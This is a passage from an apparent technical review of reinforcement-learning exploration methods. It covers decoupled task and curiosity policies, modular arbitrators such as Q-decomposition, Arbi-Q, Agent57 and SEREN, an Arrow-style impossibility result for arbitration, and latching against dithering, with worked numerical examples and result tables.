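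In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms when the bonus carried over from game to game. With task reward added, carrying the bonus over still led agents to more rooms, but their average score was about the same. When both rewards stopped at the end of the game, a single head did slightly better than two, although Burda and colleagues had expected two to help because each would get its own training signal. That comparison kept the weight λ fixed, so it doesn't test whether separate estimates help an agent adjust when λ changes.

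An agent with two value heads still has the bias of the mixed objective, because its policy maximizes the sum. In the room with the exit and the loop, an agent with λ = 1 would still loop forever.

### Learning the task from an explorer's data

In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) give the agent two policies. The exploring policy chooses all the actions during training and learns from r_E + λ·r_I. The agent records each step with its task reward but without the bonus. The task policy trains on these records at regular intervals and is the one the researchers evaluate.

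In the room with the loop, an exploring policy with λ = 1 ends up looping forever, but it will probably have taken the exit a few times while learning. From those records, a Q-learner can learn that leaving is worth 1 and that one more turn around the loop is worth at most 0.9, so the task policy leaves. The weight λ affects only how often the exit appears in the data. If the explorer never takes the exit, the task policy cannot learn about it.

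Q-learning is an off-policy method, so it can use another policy's data directly. Schäfer and colleagues also tried task policies trained with A2C and PPO, which normally learn only from their own actions. These need a correction called an importance weight:

ρ = (probability of the action under the task policy) / (probability under the exploring policy).

If the explorer takes an action 10 per cent of the time and the task policy would take it 80 per cent of the time, each example of that action counts eight times as much as usual. This weight corrects for how often the action appears in a given state, but not for how often the state appears.

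### How Decoupled RL performed

Schäfer and colleagues used two simple environments. In DeepSea, the agent crosses an N×N grid from the top left, moving down one row per step and choosing left or right. The only positive reward is 1 for reaching the bottom right corner, and every move to the right gives a penalty of 0.01/N. In Hallway, the agent must reach a goal and stay there, earning 1 on arrival and 1 for every ten steps it stays. Some versions have empty cells beyond the goal, so exploring further conflicts with staying.

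They first varied λ from 0.01 to 100. In the 10×10 DeepSea, decoupled agents whose task policy used A2C or Q-learning came close to the best possible return at almost every value of λ. Ordinary agents trained on the sum and the decoupled PPO agent did much worse at some values, particularly large ones. In Hallway, every method's performance depended heavily on λ, and none learned much when λ was very large or very small. Decoupled A2C and PPO were only slightly more robust there.

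The researchers also varied how fast the bonus faded. For the count bonus, they tried values between 0.01 and 100 for how much each visit added to the count. For ICM, they changed the learning rate of its networks. Decoupled A2C and Q-learning were again the most robust in DeepSea, while in Hallway the results still depended strongly on the rate.

These are returns with the count bonus, from five runs per method. They are averaged over evaluations made throughout 100,000 training episodes, so they reflect learning speed as well as the quality of the final policy. In "Hallway 20-20", the goal is 20 cells from the start, with 20 more cells beyond it.

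| Task | A2C, no bonus | A2C, sum | Decoupled A2C | Decoupled PPO | Decoupled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea 14 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea 20 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea 24 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSea 30 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Hallway 10-10 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| Hallway 20-20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.12 |
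| Hallway 30-30 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

The fairest comparison is between A2C trained on the sum and decoupled A2C, because both use the same learning algorithm and bonus. Across the eleven tasks, the decoupled version scored higher in four, the same in one and lower in six, in some cases by only 0.01. Its clearest gains were in the longer hallways. Schäfer and colleagues report that in some tasks decoupled agents reached high returns with up to 40 per cent fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents. Tolerance of a badly chosen λ is therefore a stronger reason to decouple than higher scores at a reasonable one.

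### States the task policy would not visit

Decoupling introduces a problem called distribution shift. The task policy learns from the states and actions the explorer chooses, which may be very different from those it would choose itself. Suppose a Q-learner overestimates the value of an action that the explorer never takes. If the Q-learner were in control, it would try the action and correct the estimate. In Decoupled RL it trains only on the explorer's data, so the error can persist and spread to the estimates for earlier states. This may be why decoupled Q-learning did badly in Hallway, where its average return with the count bonus was negative in all six versions.

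For A2C and PPO, the importance weights can become extremely large or small as the two policies diverge. In DeepSea 14, unstable weights coincided with some of the sudden drops in the task policy's return. Limiting the size of the weights made little difference.

Schäfer and colleagues also trained the explorer on the bonus alone, which removes the need to choose λ but makes the two policies differ more. In the 10×10 DeepSea, the task policy still solved the task even though the explorer never earned high returns, but in Hallway 20-20 the task policy performed worse.

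To keep the policies together, the researchers added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For the task policy, it is

α·Σ_a π_task(a|s)·log[π_task(a|s)/π_explore(a|s)],

where α sets its strength. If the task policy goes right 90 per cent of the time and the explorer 50 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37. If the explorer goes right only 10 per cent of the time, it is about 1.76. The explorer can have a similar penalty for moving away from the task policy.

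The penalties kept the policies close and made returns less variable, even when the explorer learned from the bonus alone. But α is another number to choose. Schäfer and colleagues plot results with α set to 0.1 for both policies in DeepSea, and to 0.01 for the explorer and 0.0001 for the task policy in Hallway. The penalty also partly undoes the separation, because a task policy penalized for differing from the explorer no longer optimizes task reward alone.

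### A poor result on Atari

Chen and colleagues adapted Decoupled RL as a comparison for EIPO. On the 30 Atari games where RND had beaten task reward alone, the decoupled version averaged 1.54, on a scale where an agent without a bonus scores 1. Adding the bonus to normalized task rewards averaged 427 on the same scale.

*Montezuma's Revenge*, which dominates these averages, again accounts for nearly all of the difference, because the decoupled version scored 0 there. The medians were much closer, at 1.05 for the normalized sum and 1.00 for the decoupled version. The normalized sum had the higher average score in 19 of the games and the decoupled version in 11, including *Venture*, another hard-to-explore game. Decoupling also worked as intended in *Elevator Action*, where the bonus is harmful. It scored 42,557, close to the score of agents without a bonus and more than three times that of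 the normalized sum.

The zero in *Montezuma's Revenge* is still a serious failure, since bonuses are meant for games like this. It shows that a separate explorer does not guarantee exploration. It is weaker evidence about the original method, because Chen and colleagues' adaptation differed from it in several ways. They used PPO and RND, whereas Schäfer and colleagues had trained the explorer with A2C on count or ICM bonuses.

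The penalty also differed. Schäfer and colleagues used none in their main results and small ones in later tests. The objective that Chen and colleagues give penalizes the explorer for differing from the task policy, using a KL penalty with a weight of 1. In a game where the task policy has found no reward and so has learned nothing, this could limit exploration when it is most needed. Running the adaptation without the penalty would show whether the penalty caused the failure.

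### Several explorers and one base policy

A newer method avoids importance weights by training each explorer only briefly, starting from a shared base policy. In each round of *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) copy the base policy several times and train each copy on its own bonus for N steps, with N = 5 in the main experiments. They then measure how a small change in each explorer would affect its task return, and use the chain rule to work out how to change the base policy so that its explorers do better next time. Zheng and colleagues used the chain rule similarly to learn a bonus, whereas Cho and Tran keep the bonuses fixed and update the base policy.

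Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ. Its task return is −θ², which is highest at θ = 0, and its bonus return is −(θ + 2)², which is highest at θ = −2. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step on the bonus changes θ to 0.8θ − 0.4, and two steps change it to 0.64θ − 0.72. An explorer that starts from θ = 0 ends at −0.72, where the gradient of the task return is 1.44. Raising the base parameter by 1 raises the explorer's by 0.64, so the gradient for the base policy is 0.64 × 1.44 ≈ 0.92. The base policy keeps moving until θ = 1.125, where two steps on the bonus lead to the task optimum.

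The method's final policy is the best explorer, which is the base policy after N steps on a bonus. The base policy therefore doesn't end at the optimum itself. The bonus still shapes the final policy, although only task reward is used to evaluate it during training. The final policy is optimal only if N steps on one of the bonuses can turn some base policy into the best policy for the task.

With several explorers, the base policy follows a weighted average of their gradients, with more weight on explorers that have higher task returns. A lower temperature τ widens the gap in weights. If two explorers have task returns of 0.8 and 0.2, their weights are about 65 and 35 per cent at τ = 1, and 99.8 and 0.2 per cent at τ = 0.1. Cho and Tran lower τ from 1 to 0 over the first tenth of training. But if none of the explorers finds any task reward, all the gradients are zero and the base policy learns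 nothing.

The method was tested on nine tasks where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a distant goal. These included grid mazes, mazes for a simulated ball and a four-legged robot, and a reaching task for a robot arm. Over ten runs each, the method had the highest final performance on seven tasks, and one or two other methods matched it on the other two. A recent variant of RND, added to PPO in the usual way, hardly improved on PPO in the grid mazes and failed completely with the robot arm.

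The new method also used different bonuses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the rewards instead of adding them. Cho and Tran computed these bonuses in advance from how the parts of each environment connect, to draw the agent towards distant regions. A hierarchical method with the same bonuses did worse on most tasks, which suggests that the bonuses alone don't explain the gain. When the researchers replaced their gradient with one based on importance weights, final performance was poor and varied widely between runs. Switching to ordinary training on task reward once the base policy had begun to receive some also made performance worse.

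The extra computation was moderate. Training on one of the ball mazes took 2.21 hours, compared with 1.62 for PPO. The choice of N mattered more, since two steps gave too little exploration and ten used more data without improving the final result.

### A separate value function for novelty

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, combine separate value estimates with separate policies. Their method, DEVOTE, has one network that estimates future task reward and another that estimates future novelty. An exploiting policy maximizes the first estimate. An exploring policy, which chooses all the actions during training, maximizes

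task value + β·novelty value.

Here β has the same role as λ. The researchers set β to 1 in every environment and rescale the task values to make the two terms comparable. This fixed weight affects the exploiting policy only through the data that policy receives.

The novelty signal is closely related to RND. DEVOTE starts with a set of fixed random functions and trains a network to cancel their output on the states and actions in the agent's data. The output that remains is the novelty signal. The second value network then learns to predict how much novelty the exploring policy will reach later.

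The task value has to be estimated as if the exploiting policy will choose the later actions. Suppose one step leads into the room with the exit and the loop, where the explorer currently keeps looping. If the explorer were assumed to stay in control, entering the room would seem worthless for the task. The exploiting policy leaves at once, so under it entering is worth 0.9.

Training the value estimates separately helped here, unlike in the RND experiment. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained a single value function, the random functions added noise to the reward it learned from. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, separate training brought the value estimates closer to the returns the policy earned.

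Separate policies also allow one part of the agent to be reset without the other. A network trained for a long time on a changing target can lose its ability to learn, and novelty is always changing. Every 250,000 steps, DEVOTE moves the novelty value network and the exploring policy halfway towards new random settings, leaving what the agent has learned about the task intact. In a maze without task reward, agents without these resets eventually stopped reaching new places.

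Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the balance between the two rewards on two robot tasks in which an easy reward leads to a dead end. In one, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocks the direct path. In the other, a robot arm earns reward for lifting an object but gets no hint about where to put it. DEVOTE had the highest return on both and reached the goals earlier than four other methods, including RND, with five runs each. The tests of DEVOTE's individual components measured how much of an environment the agent covered without task reward, so they don't show how much the separate exploiting policy contributed.

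### Curiosity as a lower-priority objective

Separate value estimates also allow an agent to combine the rewards in some other way than adding them. Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, treat curiosity as one of several objectives, alongside needs such as energy and physical health. For each objective k, the agent uses Q-learning to estimate a value V_k. It then picks the action with the highest

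V = −Σ_k exp(−(V_k − c_k)),

where the designer chooses the constant c_k to set the objective's priority. In their experiments, this was 5 for the basic needs and 0 for curiosity.

Suppose health and curiosity both have a value of 2. The health term is −exp(3) ≈ −20.1 and the curiosity term is −exp(−2) ≈ −0.14. Raising health by 1 improves the total by 12.7, while raising curiosity by 1 improves it by less than 0.1. If health were 7, the two terms would be equal, and so would the gains from raising either value by 1. The formula acts like a λ that is about 0.007 when health is poor and rises to 1 when health is good, without any change to the constants.

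Al-Husaini and Rolf compared this method, C-MORE, with an ordinary weighted sum in two grid worlds, using ten runs of 100,000 steps each. Both worlds had valuable places far from the start and harmful places along the way. C-MORE explored reliably while maintaining the agent's energy and health. The weighted sum explored too much, took unnecessary risks and tended to neglect the agent's basic needs.

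The worlds were small, and the researchers chose the scale of the curiosity reward by hand. At least one constant in their formula for that reward is probably a misprint, because with the printed values the reward would be between about 7.5 and 7.9 in every state and would hardly favor new places over familiar ones. The priorities also depend on the scale of the rewards. If all the health rewards were ten times larger, a constant of 5 would give health much less protection, because the agent would reach that value after a tenth of the effort.

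## Arbitrators that choose which motive acts

An agent with separate value estimates for task reward and curiosity needs a rule that turns them into a single action. Al-Husaini and Rolf specified their rule in advance. Other researchers have built arbitrators that learn from experience which module to follow. Each module is a learner with its own reward function, such as one for the task or one for curiosity. The simplest arbitrator takes only the modules' numerical outputs as input.

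### Adding up the modules' values

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each module sends the arbitrator a value for every available action. The value estimates the return, measured in the module's own reward, if the agent takes that action now and then continues acting. The arbitrator adds the modules' values for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum. Whether the method works depends on how the estimates assume the agent will act afterwards.

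Suppose an agent stands between two doors. The left door gives a task reward of 1, the right door gives a curiosity bonus of 1 (with λ already included), and going through either one ends the episode. The agent can also wait. With γ = 0.9, modules that use Q-learning report these values:

| Action | Task module | Curiosity module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right door | 0 | 1 | 1 |
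| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The task module assigns waiting a value of 0.9 because the agent can still take the left door, the best move for the task, one step later. The curiosity module also assigns it 0.9, because the agent can then take the right door, the best move for curiosity. Each value would be correct if that module controlled the agent from the next step on. But the agent can't go through both doors, so it can never obtain the sum of 1.8. It acts on that sum anyway and waits forever.

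*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses this example for rewards of any size and calls such a state an attractor. The agent can freeze even when the motives are unevenly matched. With a task reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, it freezes for any bonus between about 0.11 and 9. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because waiting has a strictly higher sum than any other action.

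Sarsa avoids the problem because it is on-policy, so each module learns from what the agent does next. If the agent keeps waiting, every full update multiplies each module's value for waiting by 0.9. After six updates the sum has fallen from 1.8 to about 0.96, and a door becomes the better choice. Once the agent regularly takes the left door, waiting is worth 0.9 to the task module and nothing to the curiosity module.

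The same reasoning works in general. If every module estimates the value of the arbitrator's own policy, the sum of their values satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ·max_a′ Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the sum of the modules' rewards and E denotes the expected value. This equation defines the optimal action values for the summed reward, and it has only one solution. Off-policy modules break it because each takes its own maximum before the arbitrator adds the values, and a sum of separate maxima can be larger than the maximum of the sum. The proof requires every module to see the full state and to use the same discount factor.

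Q-decomposition with a curiosity module is therefore another way of maximizing the mixed objective, and it has the same bias. (Off-policy task values suit DEVOTE, whose exploiting policy does the task by itself. In Q-decomposition, no module ever takes over.)

Laroche and colleagues tested both kinds of module in Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 pieces of fruit and two ghosts that move at random. The reward was 1 for each piece of fruit and −10 for touching a ghost, and every possible fruit position had its own module. With off-policy modules and γ = 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With on-policy modules and the same discount factor, it played almost optimally. The proof didn't strictly apply here, because the fruit modules received only part of the state.

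Off-policy modules also did well at γ = 0.4. In the two-door example, the agent never freezes if γ is 0.5 or less. For deterministic tasks with four actions, where the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative, Laroche and colleagues prove that γ = 1/3 is low enough to prevent freezing. But at that discount factor, a reward ten steps away counts for less than 1/50,000 of its value, so this remedy works poorly when the agent has to search for distant rewards. A low γ also made learning more sensitive to noise. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, on-policy modules at γ = 0.9 did better than off-policy modules at γ = 0.4, even when the on-policy modules had 100 times the noise variance.

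### Why no arbitrator can meet every reasonable condition

Adding values makes sense only if the modules measure reward in comparable units. Suppose they report these values for three actions:

| Action | Task | Curiosity | Sum | Sum with curiosity × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.2 |

With the sum, the agent chooses B, a compromise that neither module ranks first. Multiplying all the curiosity module's rewards by ten changes the choice to C, although both modules still rank the actions as before.

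*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) describes two older rules. Under Top-Q, the agent follows the module with the highest single value. Here that is the task module, at 1.0, so the agent takes A. Under W-learning, the agent follows the module that would lose the most if ignored. The task module would lose 0.8 if the agent took C, and the curiosity module would lose 0.9 if it took A, so the agent takes C. The three rules lead to three different actions from the same values, and rescaling one module's values can change the result under any of them.

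Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, proved that no rule can avoid this without giving up something else. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list the five conditions involved, which amount to the following:

- Universality: the arbitrator can handle any possible set of modules.
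- Unanimity: if every module prefers A, the arbitrator selects A.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether A ranks above B does not depend on any third action.
- Scale invariance: rescaling one module's values does not change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module gets its way all the time.

With three or more actions, no arbitrator satisfies all five conditions. The proof treats the modules as voters and the actions as candidates, which reduces the problem to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Under independence, the choice between actions A and B can depend only on the modules' values for those two actions. Under scale invariance, the size of those values doesn't matter, only which action each module ranks higher. Arrow proved that no rule based only on these rankings can satisfy the remaining conditions.

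Suppose there is one task module and one curiosity module. The task module ranks A above B, the curiosity module ranks B above A, and the arbitrator follows the task module. Now add an action C, so that the task module ranks the actions A, B, C and the curiosity module ranks them B, C, A. The arbitrator still puts A above B, and it puts B above C because both modules do. It must therefore put A above C, even though only the task module does. Repeating this step with the actions in other roles shows that the arbitrator follows the task module in every disagreement, which makes that module a dictator. If the arbitrator had followed the curiosity module at the start, that module would be the dictator. A similar argument rules out treating the first disagreement as a tie. The argument needs a third action, so it does not apply when there are only two.

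The theorem requires that neither rescaling one module's values nor adding a constant to them changes the arbitrator's choice. Allowing for an added constant is reasonable because, in a task that never ends, a module that receives an extra 0.1 on every step has higher values but the same preferences. Invariance to rescaling alone would not rule out an arbitrator that multiplies the modules' values together instead of adding them, provided no value is ever negative. Making one module's values ten times larger would make every product ten times larger, so the choice would stay the same. In the table, this rule picks B at any scale.

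Q-decomposition, Top-Q and W-learning violate scale invariance, as does any sum with a fixed λ. Choosing the action with the most first-place votes violates independence, because a new action can take votes from action A and let action B win. EIPO, the constrained method of Chen and colleagues, comes close to violating non-dictatorship because, in its ideal form, the bonus affects only the choice between policies that are equally good for the task.

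### An arbitrator with its own reward

Bhat and colleagues argued for a "benevolent dictator", a special module that makes the final choice, but they did not specify how it should decide. Simpkins and Isbell supplied an algorithm, Arbi-Q, in which the dictator is an arbitrator that learns by reinforcement. At each time step the arbitrator picks a module, and the agent takes the action that this module values most, except for occasional random moves. All the modules learn from the result. The arbitrator receives a separate reward for the agent's overall goal and uses Sarsa to learn which module to pick in each state. It never uses the modules' values, so their scale cannot directly affect its choice.

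Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q on a 5×5 grid where a bunny has to find food and avoid a wolf. The food module received a reward of 1 for a meal and −0.1 for every other step. The wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. The arbitrator received 1 for a meal, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. They compared Arbi-Q with GM-Sarsa, which is equivalent to Q-decomposition.

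With these rewards, the two methods reached similar scores. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, as might happen if a programmer replaced it with a module written for another project. Each safe step now earned the wolf module as much as a meal earned the food module. GM-Sarsa settled at a clearly lower score, while Arbi-Q did as well as before. Arbi-Q also did as well with Q-learning modules, because it needs only each module's preferred action. Simpkins and Isbell present these results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

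Arbi-Q may only have moved the problem into the arbitrator's reward, though. Someone still has to decide that a meal is worth 1 and a safe step 0.5, and these numbers determine how much risk the bunny should take for food. The comparison also favored Arbi-Q, because its arbitrator learned from the same score that the researchers used to judge both methods, while GM-Sarsa learned only from the modules' own rewards.

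Simpkins and Isbell think that being able to reuse modules without changes is worth the small extra work of designing a separate reward for the arbitrator. To find that reward, they suggest that a designer ask why the bunny should eat and avoid the wolf (to live longer), or think of the reward as a video game score. They admit that the right reward is not always obvious. Still, a designer who adds up modules has to put them all on a common scale and check it again whenever someone replaces one. Arbi-Q needs only one reward for the overall goal, and that reward can stay the same when the modules change.

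If such a reward exists, the agent could also learn from it directly, without modules. Simpkins and Isbell answer that choosing between two modules is easier than choosing between four moves. The bunny's world has 15,625 states, so the arbitrator's table of values has 31,250 entries and the two modules add another 5,000, compared with 62,500 for a single learner. The saving is larger when the arbitrator can ignore part of the state. Simpkins and Isbell also made a comparison with single learners but left it out of the paper, because earlier research had already found that GM-Sarsa did better on the same problem.

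Curiosity makes it harder to choose the arbitrator's reward. In the room with the exit and the loop, an arbitrator that receives only task reward learns to pick the task module however large the bonus is, which removes the bias. But in *Montezuma's Revenge*, neither module produces any task reward before the agent reaches the first key, so the arbitrator can't learn to prefer the curiosity module. Adding the bonus to the arbitrator's reward would let it learn this preference, but would also bring back λ.

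### Learning a weight for each module

Arbi-Q follows one module at a time, so it can't choose a compromise. In the table of three actions, it never takes B, which is second best for both modules. Gupta and colleagues address this with GRACIAS, in which the arbitrator gives each module a weight between 0 and 1 in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the modules' values. If the curiosity values are ten times too large, weights of 1 for the task and 0.1 for curiosity restore the original sums, and the agent takes B. Giving one module a weight of 1 and the rest 0 reproduces Arbi-Q.

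GRACIAS's arbitrator learns its weights from the overall reward, using a deep learning algorithm for continuous actions. For any fixed weights, the choice still depends on the modules' scales, so GRACIAS is not strictly scale-invariant and the arbitrator has to learn to compensate. Nguyen and Nguyen's ACWI also learns a weight for each state, but it applies the weight to the reward, so the value estimates take time to adjust when the weight changes. GRACIAS applies the weight to the values, so a new weight takes effect immediately.

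The modules in GRACIAS use Q-learning, which lets them reuse old experience but also brings back the false assumption that each module will choose every action from the next step on. Gupta and colleagues rely on the arbitrator to correct for this. In the two-door example, an arbitrator trained on task reward could do this by lowering the curiosity module's weight below about 0.11, which makes the left door the best choice.

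Gupta and colleagues tested GRACIAS in the bunny world, on a racetrack and in the Atari game *Q\*bert*. They report that it was highly robust to different reward scales, while the performance of previous methods fell significantly. A drop would be surprising for Arbi-Q, one of the methods they compared, because it doesn't use the modules' values to choose which one acts. In *Q\*bert*, GRACIAS performed about as well as Double DQN, a standard variant of Q-learning, and learned faster.

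### How far these results apply to curiosity

The modules in these experiments dealt with food, predators or other parts of a task, as they do in more recent applications. None of the experiments had a curiosity module. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, for example, Shtossel and Kaminka study groups of robots with too little memory to represent every possible interaction.

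The impossibility result applies unchanged to curiosity, because it concerns only the values that modules output. The proof for Q-decomposition covers any bonus that is fixed for each state and action. Real bonuses fade, so the curiosity module's values would lag behind them, and the sum would be wrong for a while even with on-policy learning.

Arbi-Q's robustness is less certain to carry over. Multiplying all the bonuses by 10 would leave the curiosity module's highest-valued action unchanged. But that action changes as places become familiar, so what the arbitrator has learned about following the module in a given state can soon be out of date. Finding out how much this matters would require an experiment with a fading bonus.

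### Choosing among 32 policies

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) applied a learned arbitrator to curiosity on a large scale. It builds on another DeepMind agent, Never Give Up, which trained 32 policies in one neural network. Each policy had its own curiosity weight λ, from 0 (task reward alone) to 0.3. The discount factor also varied, from 0.997 for the policy with no curiosity bonus to 0.99 for the policy with the highest λ.

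Never Give Up computed its bonus by multiplying an episodic measure of novelty by an RND error rescaled to a factor between 1 and 5. It averaged 8,400 points in *Pitfall!*, where earlier agents without demonstrations or hand-crafted features had failed to score any.

Never Give Up played every policy equally often, whether or not it was useful in a particular game. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) added a bandit that picks one of the policies before each episode. Its reward is the episode's undiscounted task score. The bandit uses only recent episodes, because a policy that is useful early in training may not be useful later.

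Because the policies have different discount factors, the bandit also chooses how far ahead the agent plans. Agent57 raised the highest discount factor to 0.9999. At that value, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth 90 per cent of an immediate one, compared with 5 per cent at 0.997 and about 0.004 per cent at 0.99.

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, which is about 42 years of play at normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (Kapturowski et al., 2022) reduced the number of frames needed about 200-fold with an agent based on Agent57.

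These results involve curiosity but don't isolate the arbitrator's effect, because Agent57 also used separate networks for the values of task reward and bonus and trained on longer stretches of play.

Before the first task reward, Agent57's bandit has no more guidance than the one in AIRS, but this matters less because 31 of Agent57's 32 policies receive a curiosity bonus. The bandit also shares the other weakness of AIRS. It credits only the policy that later scores from a discovery, even if another policy made that discovery.

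### Paying a cost to explore

Yu, Mguni and colleagues (2022), in *SEREN*, let the arbitrator change policies at any step instead of once per episode. One policy, the exploiter, maximizes task reward, and an exploring policy tries to reduce uncertainty. A third component, the switcher, decides in each state which of the two acts. It pays a fixed cost c for every step it gives to the exploring policy. (Yu and colleagues call this cost β, but it isn't a weight on the bonus.)

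They measure uncertainty by disagreement. The exploiter has several networks that all estimate the same action value, and the uncertainty L is the variance of their estimates. For three networks with estimates of 1, 2 and 3, L is 1. For estimates of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, it is 0.01. The switcher maximizes the expected discounted sum of

−L − c·(1 if the exploring policy acts, 0 if not).

Suppose c is 0.2 and one exploring step would reduce the discounted sum of later uncertainty by 0.3. The step is worthwhile because the reduction is larger than c. Once the networks mostly agree, a similar step might reduce the sum by only 0.03, so the switcher leaves the exploiter in control.

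Yu and colleagues prove that the number of switches to the exploring policy goes to zero as the uncertainty does. The agent therefore ends up following a policy trained on task reward alone, and the designer doesn't have to set a schedule. (Their analysis also assumes from the start that the total number of switches is finite.)

The minus sign in the printed formula for the exploring policy's reward, −L for the action it takes, is probably a mistake. The policy has a discount factor of only 0.05, so that it largely ignores distant rewards that might soon be out of date. With so short a horizon, a reward of −L would lead it to actions whose values are already well known. In one of the paper's comparisons, the same exploration objective appears as a positive bonus for disagreement.

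That comparison is the most direct test of a learned switch against a sum. Yu and colleagues added the disagreement bonus to the task reward of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. They compared this agent with SEREN on eight robot tasks, with five runs of 200,000 steps each. SEREN did better or about equally well on seven. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the seven include near-ties, but it suggests that switching can use the same information at least as well as adding it to the reward.

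SAC performed much better with SEREN than alone on *Ant*, *Hopper*, *Humanoid* and *Walker2d*. The robots in these tasks receive reward for moving forward from the first steps of training, so the results are weak evidence of how well SEREN finds rare rewards. Yu and colleagues also used a small grid world in which only the goal gives a reward. A Q-learning agent with SEREN reached the goal consistently within 100 episodes, while one that explored through occasional random moves had not learned a sensible policy after 150. But the second agent had no bonus, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the switch from the benefit of looking for uncertainty.

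In tests on two of the robot tasks, SEREN did worse with RND as its bonus than with disagreement, but still at least as well as SAC alone.

SEREN also replaces λ with another number that depends on the units of reward. L is the variance of estimated task returns, so multiplying the task reward by 10 multiplies L by 100. In the example above, the late exploring step would reduce uncertainty by 3 instead of 0.03, and the switcher would choose it even though the task had not changed. The designer would have to multiply c by 100 to restore the original behaviour.

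The switcher's objective doesn't include task reward either. A fixed penalty for interrupting the exploiter stands in for whatever the agent gives up by exploring. The penalty is 0.2 whether the exploiter is about to reach a reward of 100 or has no reward nearby.

The 2026 methods of Diaz-Bone and colleagues and of Cho and Tran avoid this decision by using their explorers throughout training. This means they cannot switch to the wrong policy, but they also cannot save time by exploring only in states where the agent still has something to learn.

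## When to switch motives, and whether the agent stays consistent

An arbitrator that gives control to one motive at a time also has to decide how long each motive stays in control. SEREN can switch policies at every step, while Agent57's bandit keeps the same policy for a whole episode. The timing of switches affects what an agent accomplishes even when the total amount of exploration stays the same.

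### Dithering

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with a task goal ten steps to the left and an unexplored room ten steps to the right. The task policy always goes left and the exploring policy always goes right. If the arbitrator tosses a coin at every step to choose the policy, the agent needs 100 steps on average to reach one of the ends. If the arbitrator keeps each choice for five steps before tossing again, the average is 20, and if it keeps each choice for ten steps, the agent arrives in ten.

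This is dithering, which means switching between activities so often that neither makes much progress. Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, explain that dithering is wasteful because a new activity usually takes time or effort to start. An animal has to walk to water before it can drink, so if it turns back halfway, it gains nothing from the walk.

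An agent that maximizes the sum of the two rewards is somewhat protected against turning back. Each step towards the goal also takes it further from the room, so it has more reason to continue than it had to start. But this protection is weak. With γ = 0.99 and equal rewards at both ends, one step to the left makes the goal worth only about 2 per cent more than the room. An error of a few per cent in either estimate can make the agent turn back, and estimates of curiosity rewards keep changing as the bonus fades.

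### Durations, switching costs and thresholds

The simplest way to keep an agent from switching motives too often is to make it follow a motive for a minimum time. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026), for example, a simulated agent in a maze must explore for seven steps after each reward before it can head for the reward again.

Another cure is to charge the agent a fixed cost for each switch. With a cost of 0.1, an agent that is working on its task starts exploring only when exploring looks better by more than 0.1, and it returns only when the task looks better by more than 0.1. Smaller fluctuations no longer cause a switch. (SEREN's cost for each exploring step makes exploring rarer, but it doesn't make a switch back to the task any harder.)

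Designers can also set unequal thresholds directly, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Engineers call this hysteresis. Rohlfshagen and Bryson call it a latch, and they measured its effect on simulated animals with hand-written priorities. Each animal's stores of food and water fell by 0.1 per step. When a store dropped below 200, the animal went to find more, and each step of eating or drinking then added a net 1. Without a latch, it stopped as soon as the store was back at 200. With a latch of 100, it carried on to 300. The animals groomed one another only when they needed neither food nor water, and explored only when they had nothing else to do. These are the average numbers of steps, out of 5,000, that they spent on each activity, not counting the walking in between:

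| Latch | Eating | Drinking | Grooming | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 443 | 443 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 452 | 452 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 478 | 479 | 454 | 1,414 |
| 100 | 494 | 498 | 468 | 2,037 |

Without a latch, the animals walked back and forth between food and water and never explored. A latch of 10 was too small to help because it provided a reserve for 100 steps, and a walk across the simulated world could take 212. A latch therefore has to be large enough for the reserve to outlast the time needed to start the next activity.

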